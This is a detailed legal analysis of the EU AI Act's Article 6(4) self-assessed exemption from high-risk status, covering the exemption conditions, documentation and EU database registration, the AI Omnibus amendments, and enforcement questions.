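# Self-assessed exemptions from high-risk status under the EU AI Act: documentation, registration and enforcement under Article 6(4)

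## Which systems can be exempt, and why the provider decides

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets transparency rules for some others, and sets its heaviest obligations for "high-risk" systems. Most of those obligations fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in a professional capacity.

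A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even if the system is built for a use on the Act's high-risk list. No authority has to approve that conclusion before the system goes on sale, but Article 6(4) requires the provider to document the assessment, register the system and produce the assessment when an authority requests it.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, where a failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide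 leak. The AI Omnibus narrowed this route so that features serving only convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Providers cannot claim a self-assessed exemption for systems that are high-risk under this route.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(2) makes every system with a listed use high-risk by default. These rules start to apply on 2 December 2027.

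Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's description of its product therefore affects the classification before any question of exemption arises. If the intended purpose matches none of the listed uses, the provider needs no exemption and has no duties under Article 6(4).

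### The four conditions and the profiling rule

The exemption, which the Commission calls the "filter mechanism", is in Article 6(3). An Annex III system is not high-risk where it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The AI Omnibus did not change this paragraph. The wording is the same in the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and in the earlier text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page.

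A provider does not have to argue from that general test alone. The exemption applies where the system meets any one of four conditions. Recital 53, part of the explanatory preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), illustrates each of them:

- **(a) A "narrow procedural task".** Examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates among a large number of applications.
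- **(b) Improving "the result of a previously completed human activity".** The recital's example is software that polishes the language of a document someone has already drafted, for instance to give it a professional tone or an academic style.
- **(c) Detecting decision-making patterns, or departures from earlier ones.** Software might compare a teacher's marks with that teacher's usual grading pattern and flag anomalies. The system must not be meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review".
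- **(d) A "preparatory task" to an assessment relevant to an Annex III use.** Here the recital mentions file-handling tools that index, search, process text or speech, or link data, and the translation of initial documents.

In each case the system works before or after a human judgment and leaves the judgment to a person. Software that finds duplicate job applications can be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants cannot. According to Freshfields, all four conditions are interpreted strictly in the draft guidelines. Only the Commission can add, modify or delete conditions, and it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" to do so.

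An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however narrow its task and even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The definition covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Many of the uses listed in Annex III involve this kind of evaluation. Credit scoring is the obvious case, and most tools that score job candidates or predict reoffending can't be exempt for the same reason. The systems that could realistically be exempt are clerical tools used alongside such decisions.

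### What an exemption removes

The provider of a high-risk system has the following duties, none of which apply to an exempt system. It must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, test the system against metrics fixed in advance, and examine its training data for bias (Articles 9 and 10). It must also keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions for deployers, and reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 11 to 15). Finally, it must maintain a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE marking, monitor the system after sale, and report serious incidents.

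The exemption also removes the duties that deployers of high-risk systems have. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

For the people on the receiving end, three protections disappear:

- **The fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27).** Some deployers must work out in advance whom the system could harm and how. Parliament introduced the idea, and the Council accepted what the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final compromise, calls a "light version". It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and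 health insurance.
- **Notice (Article 26(11)).** Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.
- **An explanation (Article 86).** A person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain a clear account of the system's role in it and of the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are outside this right.

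An exempt system is still subject to the Act's bans, its transparency rules for products such as chatbots, and data protection law.

If the exemption is correct, these losses are small, because the system did not materially influence any decision. They matter more when the exemption is wrong. Suppose a city buys software that its provider describes as a preparatory tool for sorting benefit claims, but in practice the software influences which claims are refused. The system is still legally high-risk, because Article 6(3) depends on what the system is and does, whatever the provider believes. But the city relies on the provider's classification, so it sends no notice and offers no explanation. A refused claimant, who has the best reason to dispute the classification, may never learn that AI was involved.

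Article 6(4) is the Act's answer to that problem. It applies to any provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk, and it contains three duties:

1. **Document.** The provider must record its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service.
2. **Register.** The provider must enter the system in the EU database under Article 49(2).
3. **Produce on request.** The provider must hand over the documentation when a national competent authority requests it.

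None of the three makes the provider wait for a reply.

### How the provider came to decide

The exemption was not in the original proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note the Council Presidency issued on 25 September, prints the competing versions of Article 6 side by side. The table compares these versions with the Act as adopted.

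| Text | When an Annex III system is not high-risk | What the provider owes | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Never | No exemption to claim | No exemption to review |
| Council position, December 2022 | When its output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision, and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk | No separate duty in Article 6 | No separate review in Article 6 |
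| Parliament position, June 2023 | When it poses no significant risk of harm | A reasoned notification before marketing | Has three months to object |
| Presidency compromise, September 2023 | When it meets one of three conditions and does not profile people | Documentation, registration, production on request | Can make random checks and order corrections |
| Act as adopted, 2024 | When it meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | Documentation, registration, production on request | Can evaluate the system and order corrections |

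National governments were the first to move away from the Commission's text. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported their worry that broad wording in Annex III would cover harmless systems. The Czech Presidency responded by adding a "horizontal level" of classification, which became the "purely accessory" test. The Council's examples were translation for information and document management, both recognisable in today's recital 53. Its recital said only that profiling should "not typically" count as accessory, which was less strict than the final law.

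Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Under this position, the provider would also assess its own system first, but would then notify an authority. The notification, perhaps a single page, would explain what the system was for and why it posed no significant risk. It would go to the national supervisory authority, or to the AI Office if the provider intended the system for two or more member states. An authority that disagreed would have three months to object with reasons, and the provider could contest the objection.

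The scheme was less strict than a licence, because Parliament's recital left providers free to sell at any time after notifying. A provider that sold before the three months were up faced a fine if its classification proved wrong. Even if the authority raised no objection in that time, it could still step in later if the system turned out to present a risk.

*CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023) noted that by the summer some governments were interested in Parliament's approach without its notification mechanism, or with mandatory criteria for the self-assessment. The Presidency's September compromise treated Annex III systems as high-risk by default but allowed an exception on fixed conditions. It turned the Council's remark about profiling into an absolute bar to exemption, and replaced notification with documentation, registration and random checks. The Presidency said these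 last three measures would ensure "traceability and oversight", but did not explain why it had removed notification.

Providers could thus no longer use Parliament's open-ended risk test, and authorities were no longer prompted to look at every claim. The criteria then became looser. The September text still required the procedural task to be "of low complexity" and allowed a system that improved on human work to affect only an "accessory factor" of the assessment. The Act drops both limits and adds the condition on decision-making patterns. Pressure for looser criteria came at least partly from Parliament, which, according to the Presidency, wanted to give providers more flexibility.

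Talks on 2 and 3 October did not settle the matter. The two sides agreed on the classification mechanism on 24 October 2023, according to a later Presidency note (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). They agreed on the whole Act in December.

### The case for prior notification, and against it

Civil-society groups attacked the exemption during the negotiations. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with 118 signatories, objected that companies subject to the law would "unilaterally decide" whether it applied to them. The signatories predicted legal uncertainty, diverging interpretations across member states, authorities without the resources to monitor the self-assessments, and an advantage for unscrupulous developers over careful ones. Because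 an agency that builds its own system is its provider, public authorities would gain the same power, as Statewatch's separate letter, *Civil society calls on legislators to ensure the AI Act upholds the rule of law*, pointed out.

The 118 signatories rejected both the Council's version and Parliament's, which required prior notification. They called for a return to the Commission's text, which had no exemption.

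"Unilaterally" is also too strong for the final law, since an authority can overrule the provider. Self-assessment is also common in this field. Even providers that accept high-risk status usually check their own compliance, because Article 43 prescribes internal control without an outside body in seven of the eight Annex III areas. But this only partly answers the objection. Providers that certify a high-risk system must still test it, keep logs and inform deployers, which gives other people something to check. There is much less to check when a provider exempts itself, since it leaves little more than a written assessment and a database entry.

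The technology trade association CCIA Europe opposed notification in its 2023 position paper, *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act*. It argued that EU product law requires authorisation before sale only in rare cases of exceptional risk, such as medicines. It said notification would cover a significant number of systems without good reason and could overload authorities to the point of deadlock. It also argued that high penalties already gave providers a strong incentive to classify their systems correctly. It proposed voluntary notification for companies that wanted an authority's opinion.

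The comparison with medicines is wrong because Parliament's text let a provider sell a system without waiting for approval. The argument from penalties depends on how likely violations are to be detected. The workload argument is stronger, because if authorities had spent three months on each notification, for every borderline document-sorting system in Europe, they could have tied up staff they needed for systems already doing harm.

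Both camps assumed that authorities would be short of people. Amnesty International and its co-signatories concluded that nobody would check the self-assessments, while CCIA Europe concluded that nobody could process the notifications. Neither estimated how many systems were involved, so the dispute over capacity went unresolved. Notification would certainly have changed who has to act first. An authority would have received each claim with reasons attached and a deadline running, whereas under the Act it must pick a claim out of the database, or hear of a problem some other way, and then request the file. The idea still has supporters. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for a procedure under which providers would register such classifications or notify national authorities of them where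 necessary.

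## What the written assessment must show

Article 6(4) requires a written assessment but does not provide a template, prescribe a method for reaching the conclusion, list the required contents or set a period for keeping the file. It also does not require the provider to update the assessment when the system changes. The AI Omnibus did not change this. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, only confirms that a provider claiming the exemption "remains obligated to document its assessment".

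The rules for high-risk systems are much more detailed. Under Article 11, the technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including the system's design, training data, test results and human oversight measures. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, under Article 18, retain it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up, and the Omnibus extended that option to slightly larger firms. Nobody has to draw up a form for exemption claims, so a small company that claims an exemption has to design its own document.

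The word "assessment" implies some reasoning, so merely asserting that a tool is "preparatory" is probably not enough. But an authority that received a two-line assessment would struggle to tell from the Act alone what was missing.

### The draft guidelines

The most detailed official guidance on what the assessment must show is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue such guidelines, with practical examples. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, before the Omnibus became law, and took comments until 23 July.

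The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed the text as a draft in early September. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the Commission could still revise the interpretations described here.

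Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But authorities are likely to start from the guidelines, and a provider that departs from them will probably have to explain why.

In paragraph 115 of the draft, the European Commission lists what the assessment should contain:

1. a description of the system's intended purpose;
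2. an explanation of why the system falls under Annex III;
3. the condition or conditions in Article 6(3) that apply, with reasons;
4. an explanation of why the system does not profile people.

The list does not include test results, sample outputs or the system's version number, so a provider could complete the document without ever having run the software. The Commission adds only that the provider should record the assessment so that it is available to a market surveillance authority "at any time". Read literally, this means keeping the file indefinitely.

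The intended purpose matters most because the rest of the assessment depends on it. The European Commission looks for it across all the provider's materials, including contracts, terms of service and advertising. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Banning high-risk use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose sales examples promote it. An outsider can therefore compare the assessment with the provider's website. If the assessment describes "document sorting" and the website advertises "find your best candidates", the difference would be good evidence against the claimed exemption.

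The assessment must explain why Annex III applies, even though it argues for a lighter classification, because the exemption exists only for systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The provider therefore has to name the listed use and concede that its system serves it. A provider that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to argue instead that its system has no listed use, since Article 6(4) would then not apply.

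### How the Commission reads the conditions

The European Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so a provider cannot rely on any other ground. It interprets them strictly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

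Condition (a), a narrow procedural task, depends mainly on whether the system makes a value judgement. The system may reformat data or sort it into fixed categories, but it may not label material "useful" or "less useful", and scores and rankings are likely to disqualify it. In one of the Commission's examples, a system scans visa files, converts them to text, puts the papers into folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. It could be exempt, provided it does not hide documents, suggest next steps or assess the applicant's credibility.

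A preparatory task under condition (d) must come before the assessment it prepares for, whereas a procedural task can also take place during the assessment. The output of a preparatory task must also be general. Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant law and internal guidance could qualify, but not software that recommends what to do in a particular case.

Condition (b), improving completed human work, covers refinements that do not change the outcome. The Commission points out that the legislators chose "improve" rather than "review". A system that proposes a substantially different solution falls outside the condition, and an improvement should not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. This is hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's examples, quality-assurance software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. An official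 who sees an error flagged in a benefits refusal may well reverse the decision. The Commission presumably means that the official, not the software, makes that change, but a provider relying on this condition would do well to state this in its assessment.

Condition (c), detecting decision-making patterns, gives software a larger role because a human reviewer may change the original decision after seeing the system's comparison, so the limits are tighter. A person must complete the original assessment first. The system may compare that assessment with earlier decisions, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new result. The reviewer must then reconsider the original evidence together with the system's output, so the system must explain any discrepancy it flags.

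Adding human review does not by itself make a system exempt. In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether Annex III covers a system, and high-risk systems need human oversight anyway. Human involvement is relevant only as evidence of the task the system performs, for example by showing that a person had finished the work before the software began.

Splitting a product into modules does not by itself secure an exemption. If several systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some of the modules would be exempt on their own. It treats AI agents that act through linked steps the same way. A procedural module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the case. This could exclude a lot of clerical software from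 the exemption, because sorting and extraction modules are often built to supply a module that scores or recommends.

### Whether there is a separate risk test

In paragraph 88 of the draft, the European Commission says there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk beyond the four conditions, even though Article 6(3) opens with the phrase "significant risk of harm". A system that meets one of the conditions may therefore be exempt even if some risk remains. However, the Commission tells providers in the same paragraph to interpret the conditions in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

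The two statements are compatible if material influence only helps to define what counts as procedural, preparatory or an improvement. Much of the draft fits that reading. For instance, the visa software may mark duplicate documents but not hide them, and hiding a document could change the decision. The Commission goes further with linked systems, because a module can meet a condition and still lose the exemption if the linked systems together have material influence. In those cases, material influence is in effect a separate test. A careful provider should therefore explain both why the task fits the wording of a condition and why the system's output cannot change the substance of a decision.

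*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) treats Article 6(3) as a concrete risk assessment, in which the four conditions indicate that significant risk is absent. It argues that uses are listed in Annex III because the harm they could cause is severe, and that a system may leave the high-risk class if that harm turns out to be improbable. On this reading, a tool that ranks the documents in an asylum file by usefulness might be exempt if it almost never places an important one far down the list. The Commission's reading would almost certainly not exempt the tool, because it ranks the documents.

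The Commission's reading fits the Act better, because the Commission's power to add conditions to Article 6(3) would have little point if providers could already rely on a general risk test. This reading is also harder to manipulate. Gil Gasiola and colleagues themselves warn of "risk hacking", where providers choose whichever measure of risk suits them. A provider could assign zero probability to any harm it has not yet observed, then deliberately collect little data. This would not work under fixed conditions, although a provider could still interpret a word like "preparatory" too broadly.

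### A school admissions tool

One of the European Commission's examples of a narrow procedural task is a system that sorts school or university applications by the grade or level applied for. The table shows the four elements of the assessment for this system and for a version that also scores each applicant's suitability.

| Element | Sorting by grade applied for | Sorting plus a suitability score |
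|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Puts each application into a fixed category, such as primary or secondary, using the grade stated on the form | Also rates how well each applicant suits the school, using previous marks and a personal statement |
| Why Annex III applies | Schools use the tool in their admissions process, and admission is a listed use under point 3(a) | The same, and more clearly so, since the score bears on who gets in |
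| Condition met | (a), because the category comes from the form and involves no judgement of the applicant; probably also (d), because sorting comes before anyone assesses the application | None: the score is a value judgement, which rules out (a), and an evaluation of the individual case, which rules out (d); no human assessment is complete, which rules out (b) and (c) |
| Why there is no profiling | The tool processes personal data but does not predict or judge anything about the applicant | The provider cannot show this, because the tool evaluates the applicant's abilities |

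The sorting tool's provider has a good claim to the exemption, though it might dispute that Annex III applies at all, because software that sorts forms arguably does not "determine" admission. But the Commission uses the tool to illustrate the exemption, which implies that Annex III does apply, so writing the assessment is safer.

The provider of the scoring version has few ways to defend its claim to the exemption. It could require an admissions officer to make every final decision, but the tool would still be evaluating applicants. It could also sell the scoring module separately and claim the exemption only for the sorting module. That might work if schools can use the sorting module alone and it passes nothing to the scoring module. If the sorting module sends each file to the scoring model for the right grade, the Commission would probably treat the two as a single system.

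A school could also take on the provider's obligations for a high-risk system under Article 25 if it bought only the sorting tool and changed its purpose to scoring applicants, as the European Commission notes in the draft.

A tool that sorts applications by whether the child lives in the school's catchment area is a harder case. Like the grade sorter, it uses fixed categories and makes no value judgement, so it seems to meet condition (a). But if the school admits nobody from outside the area, the category decides the outcome. The wording of the condition favours an exemption, while the rule on material influence counts against it, and the draft's general principles do not settle which prevails.

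### When the system profiles the decision-maker

Profiling can rule out an exemption that would otherwise apply. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, to catch inconsistencies before recruitment is complete. This system could meet condition (c), but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk. A provider that considered only the job applicants would miss this profiling.

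The Commission contrasts this with software that checks a public administration's past eligibility decisions for unusual patterns. That software could be exempt because it does not evaluate how individual staff perform. Customs software that rates the risk of a consignment does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling either, if the system draws no conclusions about them.

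Evaluating decisions may be difficult to separate from evaluating the people who made them. For example, recital 53 describes software that flags anomalies in a teacher's marks, but unusual marks can reflect on the teacher's reliability and performance at work. The Commission repeats the example without explaining why this is not profiling. The provider of such a tool would have to explain why in its own assessment.

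### Evidence on whether practitioners classify correctly

There is little evidence on how well practitioners apply these rules, and the main study does not examine exemption claims separately. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (*Self-Service or Not?*, 2025) built a web tool that takes users through the Act's classification rules as a series of questions, and tested it with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched. The other 67 used the tool alone, and the researchers analysed their clicks and questionnaire answers.

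Schnitzer and colleagues saw several practitioners misread key terms and misclassify their systems as a result. When asked about prohibited uses, some considered how people might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Ten of the eleven observed participants answered a follow-up survey, and only half of those who gave a rating felt confident using the tool on their own. In the larger group, 21 of the 67 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one on EU product law. Only about 9% clicked to get an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support.

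The researchers did not report what share of classifications was correct, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy. Their tool included questions about which Article 6(3) conditions applied and whether the system profiled people, but they published no separate results for either question. Most projects in the observed group were industrial, such as battery disassembly and climate control in buildings, so few would have needed the exemption. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues focused on accuracy. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it gave early evidence that self-service classification was feasible, but it used a version of the Act that was not yet final.

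The finding most relevant to exemptions is that participants in the observed sessions were more confident when they could clearly describe what their system was for. They often struggled with systems that were unfinished or had many functions. Providers of such systems would probably have the same difficulty with an exemption claim, since the written assessment starts with the intended purpose. Schnitzer and colleagues recommended an official catalogue of classified examples, because users consulted examples more than any other kind of help. The draft guidelines now partly provide one, but the researchers had finished collecting their data by February 2025, more than a year before the draft came out.

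## What goes into the EU database

The provider keeps the written assessment on file unless an authority asks for it, so the database entry is the only part of an exemption claim that Article 6(4) makes public. Since July 2026, providers have had to state their conclusion in the entry, but not their reasons.

### Who registers, and when

Article 49 requires the provider to register itself and its system before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. An authorised representative, the person in the EU appointed by a non-EU provider to act for it, can do this instead.

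The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a prototype of the database, describe two steps for registering a system. The organisation first registers as a provider and proves its identity, with documents that vary between member states. It then fills in an online form for each system. It must also upload the declaration of conformity and instructions for use if the system is high-risk, but not if it is exempt.

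The provider must also keep the entry up to date, though it has no such duty for the written assessment. If it changes the system's purpose or relies on a different condition for the exemption, it must correct the entry even if it doesn't update the assessment.

Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system under Article 49(3), but deployers do not register exempt systems. The database will therefore not show which public bodies use an exempt system.

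### The fields before and after the AI Omnibus

Section B of Annex VIII lists what the provider of an exempt system must enter in the database. It originally had nine points, but the AI Omnibus deleted points 7 and 9. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks both as deleted. In the original wording, which Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts still includes, point 7 was a "short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 was the list of member states where the system was available.

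The last column of the table covers systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a non-public section of the database.

| Point | What the provider enters | Original Act | Since 27 July 2026 | Non-public section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's name, address and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Details of anyone submitting the entry for the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
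| 3 | Details of the authorised representative, if any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Trade name and any other reference that identifies the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Description of the intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Condition or conditions in Article 6(3) relied on | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | Short summary of the grounds | Yes | Deleted | No |
| 8 | Status: on the market or in service, withdrawn, or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
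| 9 | Member states where the system is available | Yes | Deleted | Article 49(4) still refers to it |

An entry for a high-risk system contains much more. Under Section A, the provider must describe the data the system uses and how it operates. It must also attach the declaration of conformity and, in most areas, the instructions for use. It must still list the member states, a requirement the Omnibus removed only for exempt systems.

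### What a reader can still learn

The entry for the school admissions tool that sorts applications by the grade applied for would name the provider and the product, describe the purpose and cite condition (a), which covers narrow procedural tasks. Under the original rules, the provider would also have had to explain the claim briefly, for instance by saying that the tool copies the grade from the form and does not evaluate the applicant.

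Without that explanation, a reader can only check whether the purpose and the condition fit together. If the provider wrote that the tool "ranks applicants by suitability" and cited condition (a), the mistake would be obvious. If the provider wrote that it "organises school applications", a reader could not tell whether the tool sorts by grade or scores the children. Annex VIII sets no minimum level of detail for the purpose, so a provider can complete the field with a vague description.

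The entry also does not have to name the Annex III use that the system serves or explain why the system does not profile people. Neither was ever a separate field, but a provider would have found it hard to summarise its grounds for the exemption without mentioning profiling.

A parent or journalist can still use the entry to contact the company and to compare the system's stated purpose with the company's advertising. Article 6(4) gives them no right to see the assessment itself.

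The database is harder to search by country because its entries don't list member states. A reader in Portugal can see a provider's address in Lithuania, for example, but not whether Portuguese schools can buy its software.

### The non-public section

Article 71(4) makes the database public. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, the information must be accessible in a user-friendly way and "should be easily navigable and machine-readable". The main exception is the secure section that Article 49(4) creates for systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems can access it.

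Article 49(4) applies to exempt systems even though it refers to "high-risk" ones. It expressly covers registrations under paragraph 2, which deals only with exempt systems, and it specifies which Section B fields apply to them. An exempt tool for sorting visa files would therefore be registered in the secure section, not the public part.

Those fields are points 1 to 5, 8 and 9. Statewatch's *Annex II*, a civil liberties group's copy of the registration rules, marks the fields that do not apply to police and migration systems, including point 6. The entry therefore does not show which condition the provider relies on, and even the supervising authority has to request the assessment to find out. Secrecy may justify hiding this from the public, but it does not explain why the provider can withhold it from an authority that already has access to the secure section.

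The Omnibus deleted point 9 from Annex VIII but did not amend Article 49, so Article 49(4) still requires that item "as applicable". This looks like a drafting oversight. Providers will likely enter only points 1 to 5 and point 8, and they would face little risk for omitting a field that no longer exists.

### Critical infrastructure

High-risk systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, are excluded from the EU database by Article 49(1) and registered nationally under Article 49(5). Article 49(2), which covers exempt systems, contains no such exclusion.

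Read literally, the Act puts exempt infrastructure systems in the public EU database and high-risk ones in a national register. This is a strange result if the purpose of national registration is to protect sensitive facilities. In its answers about the prototype, the European Commission says that infrastructure systems belong in a national database, without distinguishing exempt systems from high-risk ones. That suggests the Commission may treat them alike, but an answer on a prototype website cannot change Article 49(2). A provider of an exempt infrastructure system should ask the national authority before registering it.

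Few providers are likely to face the problem, because the listed use covers only safety components, a category that the Omnibus narrowed. A tool that sorts a water company's maintenance requests, for example, will usually fall outside Annex III, so its provider will have no exemption to register.

### The dispute over ending registration

The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would have ended registration for exempt systems while still requiring providers to document their assessments and show them to authorities. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act described this more mildly as "reducing the registration burden".

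The case for the change was about cost. The European Commission wrote in the proposal that its consultations had found obstacles to applying the Act, including late appointment of national authorities and a lack of technical standards. Those were reasons to postpone the high-risk requirements, but they had little bearing on the short registration form for exempt systems. The Commission expected its AI measures as a whole to lower compliance costs, but its public summary gave no separate figure for registration.

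IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society and some legislators heavily criticised it as a possible enforcement loophole. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised keeping registration, arguing that removing it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

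A provider unsure whether its tool qualifies for the exemption already avoids a great deal of compliance work by claiming it. Under the Commission's proposal, it would also not have had to register the tool in the EU database, so the providers with the weakest claims would have gained the most from making them. Authorities could still have requested a provider's assessment, but often would not have known it existed.

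Parliament and the Council restored the registration requirement in their provisional agreement of 7 May 2026. The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* that providers would "again" have to register systems they considered exempt. The law firm Travers Smith, in *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, called this a reversal of earlier drafts and noted that providers would have to submit less information. The final regulation deleted points 7 and 9 of Section B and left the rest of the section unchanged.

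Recital 22 of the AI Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate, and that this change does not undermine protection.

Deleting the list of member states is easier to defend than deleting the summary of grounds. Keeping the list current could be a recurring chore for a company that sells software online across the EU, particularly a small one. The summary would have taken little extra work, because the provider must write the full assessment anyway and could have condensed it into a few sentences. A short summary also need not reveal trade secrets, though a provider might worry about disclosing how its product works.

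Authorities lose less than the public does, since they can still request the full reasons. The summary was the only statement of those reasons that the Act made available to everyone else. The compromise kept the most valuable feature of registration, a record that the claim exists, but made a very small saving by removing the field that would have helped outsiders judge that claim.

### When the duty starts

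The amended Act does not give a clear start date for registration. Article 113 sets a general date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The Omnibus added one for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most of the duties of providers and deployers. The registration duty in Article 49 is in Section 5, which the exception does not mention.

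On a literal reading, the duty to register has applied since 2 August 2026. Henning (2026) pointed out this possibility just before that date in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. The drafting supports this reading, because the legislators chose the delayed provisions with some care and even kept Article 6(5), on the Commission's guidelines, out of the delay. Their reasons for the postponement also support it. They mainly cited the lack of standards and national authorities, and a provider does not need a technical standard to register.

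But the literal reading is problematic for exempt systems. Article 49(2) applies when a provider has concluded that its system is not high-risk "according to Article 6(3)". Article 6 is in Section 1, so the high-risk rule, the exemption from it, and Article 6(4), which ties the exemption to registration, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider has no legal reason to reach the conclusion that triggers the duty to register.

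Section 5 also includes the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that its high-risk system meets the requirements of Section 2, and it would make little sense to demand this more than a year before those requirements apply. But the section contains the rules on technical standards too, which the EU needs in place before the requirements start. This may be why the legislators did not postpone the whole section.

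The amended Article 111(2), on existing systems, is another clue because it refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", which includes Article 49, as if the chapter had a single date for each class of system.

The Commission does not appear to have said directly whether the Omnibus postponed registration under Article 49. Its July 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, says that the Omnibus postponed "the rules on high-risk AI systems" to 2 December 2027, but does not mention Article 49. The *Article 71* page on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the database provisions, but it predates the Omnibus.

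Providers of exempt systems must probably register from 2 December 2027, when Article 6 begins to apply. The wording of Article 113 leaves some doubt, which only a court or a further amendment could remove. Providers can limit the risk by preparing the entry now, which takes little work because it needs only a few facts they already have.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the date of application has to comply with the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to recital 39 of the AI Omnibus, once one unit has been lawfully supplied, the same rule applies to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

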